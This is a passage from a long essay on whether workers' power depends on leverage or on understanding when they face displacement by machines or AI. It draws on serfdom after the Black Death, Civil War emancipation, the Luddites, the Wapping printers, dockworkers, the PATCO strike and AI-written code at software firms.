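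That lost pay is a premium for being hard to replace, so it reflects their leverage in a way the remaining wage does not. Suppose automating a worker's job would take $30,000 of computing power a year, and her employer pays her $30,000. If she leaves, the employer buys the computing power and is no worse off. She has no bargaining power because, in Nash's terms, they have no gains to divide.

A general strike would not help either. In the example where output is 10,000, it would reduce output by 100 but also save the 100 paid in wages, so the owners of the computers would still receive 9,900. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

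This depends on AI being able to replace people in every job. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist with a far more capable artificial one always available. Some people probably would, and therapists would keep some leverage over those customers for as long as the customers could pay. His model leaves out politics, so it shows how people could lose the leverage their labour gives them, but not what would happen to their votes.

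A wage of this kind is hard to defend. Today, employers who need their workers have a reason to oppose laws that would keep those workers from their jobs. If a new licensing rule barred the $30,000 worker from her job, her employer would have no reason to object, because it could buy the computing power for the same price.

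## Slaves and serfs, who were needed but powerless

Slaveholders depended almost entirely on the people they owned, who nevertheless had very little power. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber asked whether modern states' growing dependence on officials would hand power to the officials. He compared this to the socialist idea that workers would gain power because the economy could not run without them. If being indispensable were decisive, he wrote, slaves ought to have held power wherever they did the work and free men thought labour dishonourable.

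This rules out the simplest leverage account. If enslaved people understood the plantation system, it also rules out the simplest comprehension account. Slavery is not a rare exception, either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that for most of human history, employers have obtained most of their labour by force or the threat of force.

### After the Black Death

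The Black Death helps explain why some needed workers gain power, which Weber's example doesn't. It made workers scarce across much of Europe in the middle of the fourteenth century. With fewer people to farm the same land, each peasant was worth more to a lord. By about 1500, nearly all the peasants of western Europe were free. But in the east, lords were turning some of the continent's freest peasants into serfs, who could not leave without their lord's permission.

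Robert Brenner's *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) used this contrast to attack the idea that population explains who gains and who loses. English lords reacted to the plague by charging peasants impossible fees for permission to leave, and new laws held down wages. These efforts had clearly failed by 1400, and revolt and flight ended serfdom over the following century. Similar laws worked for much longer in Catalonia, where peasants won their freedom only in 1486, after raising armies and fighting. East of the river Elbe, the lords won outright and eventually took much of the peasants' land as well.

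Historians had used scarcity to explain both outcomes. In the west, they argued, peasants could demand freedom because a lord who refused might lose them all. In the east, lords short of tenants tied down the ones they had left to protect their incomes. Brenner thought both arguments made sense, one from the peasants' point of view and the other from the lords'. But if scarcity gives each side a reason to fight, it cannot explain which side wins.

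### Why scarce workers are worth enslaving

The economist Evsey Domar had worked out the lords' reasoning a few years earlier, in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). He imagines a country with so much good land that any family can start a farm. Suppose such a farm yields 100 a year. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer at least 100, which leaves nothing for him. Even if the government reserves all the land for landowners, they will compete for workers and bid wages back up to nearly 100. But if the government forbids the family to leave, their landowner can give them only what they need to survive, say 40, and keep 60. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

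On this reasoning, workers' value is the motive for enslaving them. Domar expected the motive to disappear as population grew and land ran short, because wages would fall until a free worker cost hardly more than a serf. Owning people would then be pointless, and they would become free "provided they stay poor". Employers with good enough machines would likewise have little reason to hold workers by force, but the workers would have no more bargaining power than Domar's freed serfs. (They might still own something that others wanted, such as land, and be in danger because of it.)

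Domar's main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars that it could not pay for with taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates to live on. An estate was worth little without peasants, and many peasants were leaving. Russia began to conquer the Volga valley in 1552, and people moved there for better soil and to get away from high taxes and Ivan the Terrible. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but the government gradually took away their right to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

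The richest Russian landowners had wanted peasants to stay free, because they could then attract peasants from smaller estates by offering privileges and protection. When Ivan and the civil wars after him weakened these landowners, the peasants lost powerful allies who had profited from their freedom.

Domar admitted that he could not predict the overall effect of scarcity, because it depended on what governments did and his model did not explain that. He also found his hypothesis "of little value" for England after the Black Death. He guessed that English landowners disagreed, because those who had lost most of their peasants hoped to attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted peasants to stay where they were.

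### Villages that could resist

Brenner's own explanation was that western peasants were better organised. In much of western Germany, villagers had long managed their fields together and defended their common land against lords. They used the same organisation to fix rents, secure the right to inherit and, in many places, elect their own magistrates. They then made the lords recognise these gains in village charters. East of the Elbe, lords had led the settlement of the land. Villages there were smaller and usually had a single lord and no commons, and the village head was often the lord's representative.

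The western villages had therefore already solved much of Olson's problem of getting a large group to act together. The only really large peasant revolt in north-eastern Germany in this period, in East Prussia in 1525, fits this explanation. It was centred on Samland, where settlers had left the old Prussian villages largely undisturbed. The revolt failed, as most large ones did. Brenner thought that peasants achieved more through stubborn resistance, village by village, than through open war.

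Brenner doubted the common view that western serfs became free because they could run away to towns. Towns held more than a tenth of the population in only a few regions, most runaways lacked the money or skill to set up in a trade, and town leaders often sided with the nobility. But peasants could also flee within the countryside. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), the historian Michael Postan and others argued that the plague left farms vacant there, where a runaway could start again. Brenner himself counts flight among the causes of serfdom's end in England, so his evidence is against towns as the main refuge, not against the importance of flight in general.

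### Two effects of scarcity

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer first decides how much to invest in what they call "guns", which stands for anything that makes refusal costly, including guards, the confiscation of identity papers and friendly courts. He then offers a worker terms. If she refuses, she gets

*ū* − *g*

where *ū* is what she could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm that he can do to her before she escapes. She will accept any terms at least as good as this. In the language of bargaining, the employer uses force to lower her fallback.

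He pays her only when her work succeeds, and it succeeds more often if she works harder. Each extra unit of coercion lets him cut that payment by one unit. If the work succeeds with probability *a*, a unit of coercion therefore saves him *a* on average, and he keeps adding coercion until the next unit would cost more than it saves. For example, suppose that *g* units cost him *ηg*²/2, where *η* is higher in places where the law or local resistance makes force expensive. He will then choose

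*g* = *a*/*η*

Employers who want more effort use more coercion. With *η* = 0.05, an employer uses 8 units of coercion on a worker who succeeds 40% of the time and 16 on one who succeeds 80% of the time.

When workers become scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. Effort is then worth more to the employer, so he demands more of it and uses more coercion, which is Domar's effect. But scarcity also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, and in the model this leads the employer to use less coercion. Workers with better alternatives are more expensive to motivate, so he settles for less effort, pays out less often and has less to gain from coercion.

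The overall effect on coercion depends on the gap between what the work is worth to the employer and what the worker could earn outside. Suppose a successful harvest is worth 100 and the outside wage is 40, a gap of 60. If a plague raises the value of the harvest to 120 and the outside wage to 80, the gap shrinks to 40 and coercion falls. If it raises them to 140 and 50, the gap grows to 90 and coercion increases.

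Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe after the Black Death was like the first case and eastern Europe like the second. In the east, population fell while western buyers wanted a lot of grain, and there were fewer and weaker towns to escape to. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure either effect.

An exit is also worth less if other employers use force too. In the model,

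*ū* = *w* − *γG*/(1 − *γ*)

where *w* is the wage in free work, *G* is the average level of coercion and *γ* is the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer. Suppose that free work pays 80 and *G* is 10. If one runaway in five is caught in this way, running away is worth 77.5. If four in five are, it is worth only 40.

In this model, a coerced worker who produces more for her employer is worse off because he uses more force on her, so being needed more does not always help. She gains from having a better alternative to working for him, both directly and because he then coerces her less.

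The model only partly fits the plague years. It assumes that coercive employers do not compete to attract workers, but many historians think western peasants gained because lords competed for tenants. In the main version, each employer also pays for his own coercion, whereas eastern lords had laws that bound every lord's peasants. The model can still accommodate Brenner's explanation, because a lord who faces an organised village must spend more to get the same obedience, which amounts to a higher *η*.

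### Leaving the plantations

During the American Civil War, many enslaved people who had been unable to leave gained a way out within a few months. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) describes how they used it.

At first, the South's need for its nearly four million slaves made their owners stronger. An Alabama newspaper calculated in 1861 that the Confederacy could put 600,000 white men into its army without hurting the economy, because slaves would keep working. The Union army offered slaves little refuge, and several of its commanders sent fugitives back or let slaveholders collect them.

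In May 1861, three enslaved men who had been working on Confederate fortifications reached Fortress Monroe, a Union base in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler refused to return them and gave them work. Within days, eight more people arrived, then forty-seven, and by the end of July there were nine hundred. In letters to Washington, which the historian James Oakes quotes in *DuBois's "General Strike"*, Butler explained that the Confederates could not have built their gun batteries without slaves, and that he badly needed labour himself. Everyone who crossed the lines therefore helped the Union army by depriving the Confederates of labour it could use.

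Du Bois called this movement a general strike and held that it decided the war. He estimated that it directly involved about half a million people, including 200,000 who became soldiers. Another 3.5 million remained in slavery, mostly on plantations that the Union army had not reached.

People who reached Union territory could also bargain over how they worked. In Louisiana, General Nathaniel Banks tried to send freed people back to the plantations under half-military discipline, but they resisted and the plan failed. He then sent Black representatives to find out what was needed, and set up a system with schools and land for the workers. Du Bois wrote that former slaves in the areas the army controlled now largely had wages, protection from violence and some sort of court.

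This comes fairly close to testing which variable matters, because the same people, with the same skills and schooling, gained influence once they had somewhere to go. But the war also made their labour more valuable and gave them a second employer who was fighting the first. Oakes accepts Du Bois's main claim but thinks Du Bois misjudged the North. Republicans had long predicted that slaves would flee to any Union army that marched south, and in Oakes's view the strike succeeded largely because it suited an antislavery policy that the Union had followed since the first months of the war. Oakes also finds Du Bois inconsistent on whether slaves waited until the army was ready to free them or forced the army to free them by arriving.

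### What has to be added to need

A field hand could not credibly refuse to work if an overseer could whip them back to it. Refusal becomes credible when workers can leave, because they then have something else to live on. Organising can also make refusal credible for people who stay, as it did for the Catalan peasants.

Exit and organisation both depend on some protection from force. Workers cannot leave if the authorities return every runaway, and organising is not much use if soldiers can break up a village meeting. The protection also has to last. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that southern employers needed labour both before and after the Civil War, yet used the police and the courts to coerce workers in both periods.

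The leverage account becomes true by definition if we say that every powerless group must have lacked "real" leverage, because then no case could count against it. To avoid this, we have to judge a group's exits, organisation and protection separately from what the group later won. Brenner's comparison does this reasonably well, because many of the differences between eastern and western villages came from how people had first settled the land, long before the plague.

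### Whether understanding made a difference

Nine-tenths of the enslaved people in the South could not read or write, and most lived on isolated plantations. Du Bois nevertheless says they chose to "wait, look and listen" until they could see where their interest lay. They could judge this without understanding the politics of the war in detail, but they had to know whether the Union army would send them back. Slaveholders tried hard to mislead them about that. Southern newspapers reported that Northern soldiers had cut off fugitives' ears, and there were rumours that the Yankees would sell them in the West Indies.

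Knowledge therefore affected who could escape and how soon. Du Bois thought people who could read, lived in cities or worked for hire were among the first to follow events closely. But someone on a plantation a hundred miles from the nearest Union soldier had no safe way to reach Fortress Monroe, even if they knew all about it. Oakes adds that disruption was widespread even on plantations the army never entered, so people who could not leave may still have used what they knew to resist.

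The medieval evidence can't settle the question. Laws, charters and rent records show what peasants won and lost but much less about what they knew, and there is no obvious reason to think Polish peasants understood their lords less well than English ones did. Brenner, though, includes "self-consciousness" among the sources of peasants' strength, along with solidarity and organisation. A village that elected its own magistrates and had its rights in writing probably also knew those rights better than a village run by the lord's agent. Because western peasants probably had both the knowledge and the organisation, comparing them with eastern peasants cannot show how much the knowledge mattered by itself.

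## Skilled workers who understood the machines that displaced them

English textile workers of the early nineteenth century knew their trades thoroughly and watched machines take over the work. Historians know little about what medieval peasants understood, but these workers left petitions, letters and testimony to Parliament. If understanding a system were enough to give people influence over it, the textile workers should have kept some influence over theirs.

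### The handloom weavers

In the 1780s and 1790s, spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, and employers needed people to weave it. Weavers worked at home, chose their own hours and by some accounts earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Power looms then began to move weaving into factories. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) collects the best available wage figures, in old pence (240 to the pound).

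| | Handloom weavers | Their weekly wage | Power looms in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000 to 250,000 | 75 | At least 100,000 |

Meanwhile, the cotton industry grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% by 1811–13. Acemoglu and Johnson explain how output per worker can rise while workers' pay falls. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day by hand, and a factory then makes 100 yards with two people tending power looms. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 50. But hiring another hand weaver still adds only 10 yards a day, which now sell for less, so that weaver is worth less to an employer than before.

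The power loom wasn't the only cause of the fall in wages, though. By 1820 weavers' pay had fallen by nearly 60%, but there was only one power loom for every seventeen weavers. In the first decade of the century, the machine was hardly faster than a person, yet Bolton weavers' rates for muslin were already falling. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so people had poured into it. At first, an employer who didn't like a weaver's price could find another weaver. The machine mattered more after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times the work of a weaver at home.

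Even then, the weavers lost bargaining power in part because the machine let employers hire different people. The economic historian Robert Allen points out that power looms cut costs partly because low-paid women could run them in place of better-paid men.

The weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped resisting them, probably because displaced spinners could become weavers. The spinners do not seem to have understood their machines any better than the weavers understood theirs, but they had better alternatives. By the time weaving was mechanised, spinning already had been, the cotton factories were growing too slowly to employ all the displaced weavers, and no other local industry was booming. Some weavers also refused factory work because they hated its discipline.

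Weavers had little chance of improving their position through politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, but the government let mill owners agree not to hire workers who had quit another mill nearby. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for a reformed Parliament, and cavalry charged the crowd in an attack known as the Peterloo Massacre.

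### Whether the weavers misunderstood their position

A defender of the comprehension account could say that the weavers understood cloth but not economics. Their testimony makes this hard to believe. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 what a weaver's weekly income could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, it had come to 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds by 1818–25. (They were asking for help and had reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them also described the collapse.)

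The weavers arguably understood the problem before the experts did. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind and added a chapter to his main book to say so. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably persuaded him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty while they were protesting. Weavers' pay kept falling afterwards, so Ricardo's coming to understand the problem much as they did made no visible difference to them. This is a weak test of whether such understanding helps workers, because he was only one member of Parliament and died in 1823.

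The weavers also seem to have had a fair idea of what would help. Workers in general began to share the gains from machinery only after about 1850, and Acemoglu and Johnson give much of the credit to new kinds of jobs, wider voting rights and stronger unions. A generation earlier, the weavers had campaigned for the vote and for some say over wages.

### Croppers and framework knitters

The croppers of Yorkshire are a better example of a skilled trade than weavers, because almost anyone could learn to weave. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with massive hand shears, and a careless cropper could ruin a valuable piece. Two machines threatened them. The gig mill raised the surface, and the shearing frame trimmed it.

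The croppers understood both the machines and the law. An Act of 1551 banned gig mills, and the croppers paid lawyers to argue that it was still in force. Employers replied that the Act had banned a different machine. Parliament, which didn't need the croppers' support, ended the dispute by suspending the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealing them in 1809.

The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, cited figures from a later petition. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 were out of work and 1,445 were only partly employed.

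The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, by contrast, made stockings on the stocking frame, a machine more than two hundred years old. They objected to employers who made cheap stockings by cutting up and sewing sheets of fabric from wide frames, and who hired people without proper training to do it. Their leader, Gravener Henson, preferred legal methods. He got Parliament to consider a bill against the worst abuses, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but the House of Lords rejected it in 1812.

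By then some workers in both trades were breaking machines. People called them Luddites, after an imaginary leader named Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, the attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year, and the Luddites also sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials and factory owners. One reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* offered £200 after masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs broke into a knitter's house near Nottingham.

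By breaking machines, the Luddites were trying to worsen an employer's fallback in bargaining. This had some effect for a time, and several Nottingham employers raised their rates. Parliament then set up secret committees and, as The Victorian Web describes, gave magistrates in the disturbed districts extra powers until March 1813. An Act of 1812 raised the punishment for breaking machines from transportation overseas to death, according to History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. The government also sent more than 12,000 troops. In April 1812 a cropper named George Mellor led about a hundred men against a fortified mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, but they failed to get in. The authorities hanged him and sixteen others at York the following January.

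Soldiers and judges did much to defeat the Luddites. If the government had stayed neutral, the croppers might have held out for years or won compensation. They probably would not have held out forever, because manufacturers elsewhere could have used the machines to sell cloth for less.

### Machinists and numerical control

Employers can also consider their workers' bargaining power when choosing machines. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production*, argued that employers of American machinists did this after the Second World War. Machinists cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines, and much of their skill was in judging how fast to cut and when to adjust the tool. Managers could not easily make these judgments themselves, so they depended on the machinists to decide how much work was reasonable.

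Engineers found two main ways to automate machining. In "record-playback", a machinist made one part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine could then repeat them. In "numerical control", programmers in an office turned a drawing into numbers that directed the machine. Someone with a machinist's skill had to make every recording, but a programmer who had never cut metal could write the numbers.

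General Electric developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947, just after the largest strike in its history. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, by Noble, reports that managers considered the method defective because it still needed machinists. They preferred numerical control, although it performed poorly at first and was too expensive for small firms. The US military spent $62 million developing it. Noble argues that the rejected methods were just as promising, and that companies turned them down because they left skilled workers in control.

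A serious rival explanation is that the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and a machinist could not record a movement that he could not make by hand. EBSCO attributes the success of numerical control both to its ability to automate general-purpose machines and to the greater control it gave managers. The owner of a machine shop wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument did not fit the tool-making industry, and James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, agreed that Noble had partly overstated his case. Noble has good evidence that managers wanted more control, but it is less clear that they would have chosen differently without that motive.

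If Noble is even partly right, the machinists' knowledge of metal gave them leverage because they could withhold it, and numerical control moved some of that knowledge to people in another part of the company. The machinists also understood what the managers were doing, but that gave them no say in the design. Norwegian workers had no obvious advantage in understanding the technology, but the law required employers to involve them when introducing computer-controlled machines, and operators there did more of the programming.

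The managers' plan also worked less well than they had hoped. Someone still had to notice when a program was about to spoil an expensive piece of metal, so machinists kept some bargaining power on the shop floor after they had lost the argument about design.

### The printers at Wapping

London's newspaper printers started from a much stronger position than the weavers or the machinists. A newspaper is almost worthless a day later, so even a short strike could cost an owner a great deal. The printers had strong unions and controlled who got hired. They also knew exactly which machine threatened them. Compositors set type from molten metal, but by the 1970s American journalists were typing their stories straight into computers, which made compositors unnecessary. The London unions insisted that only their members could do the typing.

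In December 1978, the owners of *The Times* stopped publishing the paper to force the unions to accept computers and new working practices. They gave in after almost a year, without winning journalists the right to type their own stories into the system. In 1981 they sold the paper to Rupert Murdoch.

Murdoch's company, News International, built a printing plant at Wapping in east London and said it was for a new evening paper. It secretly equipped the plant to produce all four of its national titles and, with the help of the electricians' union, recruited people to run it. On 24 January 1986, about 5,500 print workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved production to Wapping. It offered journalists an extra £2,000 a year to work there, and most accepted. It also sent the papers out by lorry so that railway workers could not delay them. The printers picketed for a year but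 did not stop a single night's production.

The printers at *The Times* won one dispute and lost another seven years later, over much the same technology. They understood the computers both times, but the owners' alternatives had changed. In 1979 the owners had no other way of printing the paper, and in 1986 they had a finished plant and people to run it.

Acts of Parliament from 1980 to 1984 had also made it unlawful for most unions to support one another's strikes and exposed union funds to the courts. When the largest print union told its members elsewhere not to handle Murdoch's papers, a court seized its assets of about £17 million.

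The comparison isn't perfect, because the printers also knew less about their employer's plans in 1986. The owners had announced their plans in 1978, whereas News International hid its own. A month before the strike, the company's solicitors advised in a letter that the cheapest way to get rid of the workforce would be to dismiss people while they were on strike, because strikers would lose their claims to compensation. If the printers had seen the letter, they could have stayed at work and made the company pay redundancy money.

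The printers would have had a harder time saving their jobs, because once Wapping was ready, News International could do without them whether or not they went on strike. Learning of the plan a year earlier might have helped more, since the company still depended on its old presses and a strike would have stopped its newspapers. The printers' lack of information therefore made a bad outcome worse, and may have deprived them of their last chance to prevent it.

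### Dockworkers at a chokepoint

Dockworkers on the American west coast understood their trade about as well as these other groups did, and they also faced a machine that could replace most of them. In the 1950s they still moved much of a ship's cargo piece by piece, but shipping companies were starting to pack it into steel containers that a crane could lift in minutes.

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the dockworkers' union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers bring in machines and use smaller gangs if they paid $29 million over five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers got a promise of no layoffs and a guaranteed minimum income based on a 35-hour week. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years of service received $7,920.

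The employers had good reasons to pay. One contract covered the whole coast, so a shipping company could not avoid a strike by sailing to the next port. The union helped run the halls through which employers hired dockworkers, which made replacements hard to find. Most importantly, employers could not use the new methods without either an agreement or a long fight.

Nash's formula shows what this was worth. Suppose machines would save employers 50. If the union can block the machines, the saving depends on an agreement, and each side gets 25. If employers can install them without asking, as the mill owners could, the whole 50 becomes part of the employers' fallback and the workers get none of it, even though the machines and the workers' understanding of them are the same in both cases.

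The agreement did not extend its guarantees to dockworkers without full registration, and it gave nothing to young people who might once have found work on the docks. The union had bargained for its members while letting the number of future jobs shrink.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts showed in 2024 that this kind of position can last for decades. About 45,000 of them went on strike on 1 October, after their contract ran out, and closed ports from Maine to Texas. Within three days employers had offered a raise of about 62% over six years, which would take the basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides agreed on automation in January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract the next month. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers introduce partly automated cranes only if they also hire more workers.

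The government's attitude helped the union. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days but refused, and Donald Trump publicly took the union's side before the final talks. In Britain, by contrast, Margaret Thatcher's government in 1989 abolished the scheme that had guaranteed registered dockers their jobs since the 1940s. The dockers struck, but the strike collapsed within weeks. By then much of Britain's trade passed through ports outside the scheme, such as Felixstowe, so the registered dockers no longer controlled the only route. President Reagan dismissed American air traffic controllers in 1981 even though they held a chokepoint.

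Other people can therefore take away the advantage of a chokepoint by opening another route or using the law. While it lasts, though, that advantage seems to matter much more than any difference in what workers know. The printers of 1986 and the dockworkers of 1960 had seen their replacement coming for years, but only the dockworkers could still stop the work when they bargained.

### Software engineers

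Software engineers are now going through something similar, and few groups have understood the machine better, since some of them build it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. The figure is probably lower elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

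These numbers measure who writes the code, not whether people are still needed. Human developers at Google review the AI-written code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research but people remained involved.

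OpenAI's success rates for its AI agents vary greatly by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

Human review has become the bottleneck in software development. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that AI agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms released. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the same study, requests for review nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls human review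 the new bottleneck.

Experienced engineers might have more leverage than the headline figures suggest. If code can't be released until one of them approves it, their position is a little like the dockworkers'. But most have not organised, so they bargain individually, unlike the Hollywood screenwriters who won limits on AI through a strike in 2023. Employers also have a strong incentive to automate a step that holds up everything else.

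Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found from American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Interest rates rose in the same period and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole decline. But there was a similar gap between young and older workers in other jobs that AI can do, even within the same firm.

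Lack of understanding is unlikely to explain this. Young developers have grown up with these tools, and they can read about what AI companies are planning. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. The printers had no comparable document about Wapping. But a graduate who reads the filing has no job to walk out of, and an employer who has decided not to hire her loses nothing if she objects.

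## How much understanding it takes to use bargaining power

That graduate may understand her position perfectly, but she has nothing to withhold. Other people do, and may not have noticed. In *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, 2026), Paolo Natali repeats a remark a friend heard from an experienced software engineer, who said his job was now "more like an AI manager". One AI agent writes the code, another tests it, and he reviews the result before it goes into use. Natali thought he seemed proud of this. Doing that review may give him some bargaining power, but he didn't describe his job that way.

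Leverage can help people who don't know they have it, contrary to what a defender of the comprehension account might conclude. When employers bid against one another for the same workers, the workers gain even if they don't know why the offers are improving. Some peasants in western Europe probably gained this way after the Black Death.

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone found something similar when he used economic statistics to estimate how badly a strike in one industry would disrupt others. According to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, workers' power to disrupt had some effect on their wages but little on how readily they went on strike. Perhaps employers paid more because they could see the danger for themselves.

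Knowledge matters more when workers face a single employer and have to decide what to ask for.

### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose again that workers and their employer together produce 100, and that the workers' fallback is 10. The employer's fallback is 20 if its machines are poor and 80 if they are good. The employer knows which, but the workers don't. They make one final demand, and the employer accepts if it would keep at least as much as its fallback. (This gives the workers a stronger hand than Nash's formula does, because they can claim all the gains from a deal instead of half.) Only two demands are worth considering:

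| | Employer's fallback is 20 | Employer's fallback is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers demand 80** | They get 80 | Talks fail and they get 10 |
| **Workers demand 20** | They get 20 | They get 20 |

If the two fallbacks are equally likely, demanding 80 brings the workers 45 on average. That is more than the 20 they would be sure to get by demanding 20, so they should demand 80 even though the talks will fail half the time. Workers who knew the employer's fallback would demand 80 in one case and 20 in the other, and would average 50, which is 5 more than they get without knowing it.

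If the chance of poor machines is only 0.2, demanding 80 brings in

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24

which is still slightly better than 20. Informed workers would average 32, so the knowledge is worth 8. In this example it is never worth more than about 8.6, whatever the odds.

If the workers know everything and the employer replaces its poor machines with good ones, the most the workers can get falls from 80 to 20. That loss of 60 is seven times the most that the knowledge could be worth.

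These figures are for uninformed workers who judge the odds correctly. If workers are sure that the machines are good when the machines are poor, they will ask for 20 when they could have had 80, and will end up no better off than if the machines were good. Employers therefore have a strong motive to convince workers that software could replace them, whether or not it could.

Workers lose less from overconfidence in the model. If they wrongly think the machines work poorly, they will demand 80, and when the employer refuses they end up with 10 instead of 20. But the model doesn't account for employers punishing workers for asking.

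### The air traffic controllers

American air traffic controllers understood their system very well and still overestimated how much the country needed them. In 1981 they guided 14,000 commercial flights a day. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz write in *More Than a Labor Dispute* that the controllers were certain the airlines could not do business without them.

They had some evidence for this. The ABA Journal article *August 5, 1981* reports that more than 2,000 controllers called in sick in 1970 and nearly brought commercial air traffic to a halt. Butterworth and colleagues report that when controllers at Chicago's O'Hare airport deliberately worked slowly for one day in August 1980, airlines burned nearly $1 million of extra fuel.

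Their union, PATCO, asked for a raise of $10,000 a year for every controller, a 32-hour week and full retirement benefits after twenty years. The package would have cost about $770 million. The government first offered $40 million and then somewhat more, but 95% of members voted against the settlement. On 3 August nearly 13,000 controllers went on strike, which was illegal for federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,650 did, and he fired the other 11,350.

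The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the system running with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 people from the armed forces. Airlines cut their peak flights at major airports by half. NTSB investigators reported in *Air Traffic Control System* that the system could still handle 75 to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Within four weeks, more than 45,000 people had applied to the FAA's training school, which normally produced about 1,500 controllers at a time. The people who stayed at the radar centre near Atlanta worked ten-hour days, six days a week, for the next year.

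The strikers' evidence was out of date, partly because their many earlier slowdowns and sick-outs had led officials to prepare for a strike. The head of the FAA had first drawn up the plan for reducing flights more than a year before, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*.

The strikers may also have overestimated how much the strike would hurt the big airlines. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* points out that the limits on flights threatened to put the new low-cost airlines out of business, and these had been taking customers from the established ones.

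The controllers also misread Reagan. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one of them said. The president of the pilots' union recalled that PATCO's leader claimed to have a private commitment from Reagan in return for PATCO's support in the 1980 election. A founder of PATCO who had moved into FAA management said he had warned the controllers that they would lose their jobs, but that nobody had listened.

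The strikers had some reason to think their plan could work. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* cites the view that PATCO thought it could win if every member took part. The 2,000 controllers who kept working made up about a third of the emergency workforce, so the government would have found a complete walkout much harder to withstand. But if the strikers had known how the government and their own colleagues would behave, they would probably have accepted the offer and kept their jobs, though they would have got far less than $770 million.

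### Womack's maps

The controllers trusted in their skill, but John Womack, a historian of the Mexican revolution at Harvard, argues that workers' power comes mainly from their position in the production process. In an interview in *Labor Power and Strategy* (2023), he says production is weakest where its parts connect. People who work at such a connection can stop everything that depends on it, even if their own work isn't difficult.

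He took the idea partly from John Dunlop, an expert on industrial relations who had dealt with unofficial strikes for the US government during the Second World War. Dunlop wrote in 1949 that a "strategic" worker need not be skilled.

Womack's example is the janitors of a big office building, which soon becomes unusable without them. Butterworth and colleagues quote the labour expert Harley Shaiken, who said that janitors had proved harder to replace than air traffic controllers. But Shaiken gave a different reason from Womack's, that the janitors had built alliances with other unions and with their communities.

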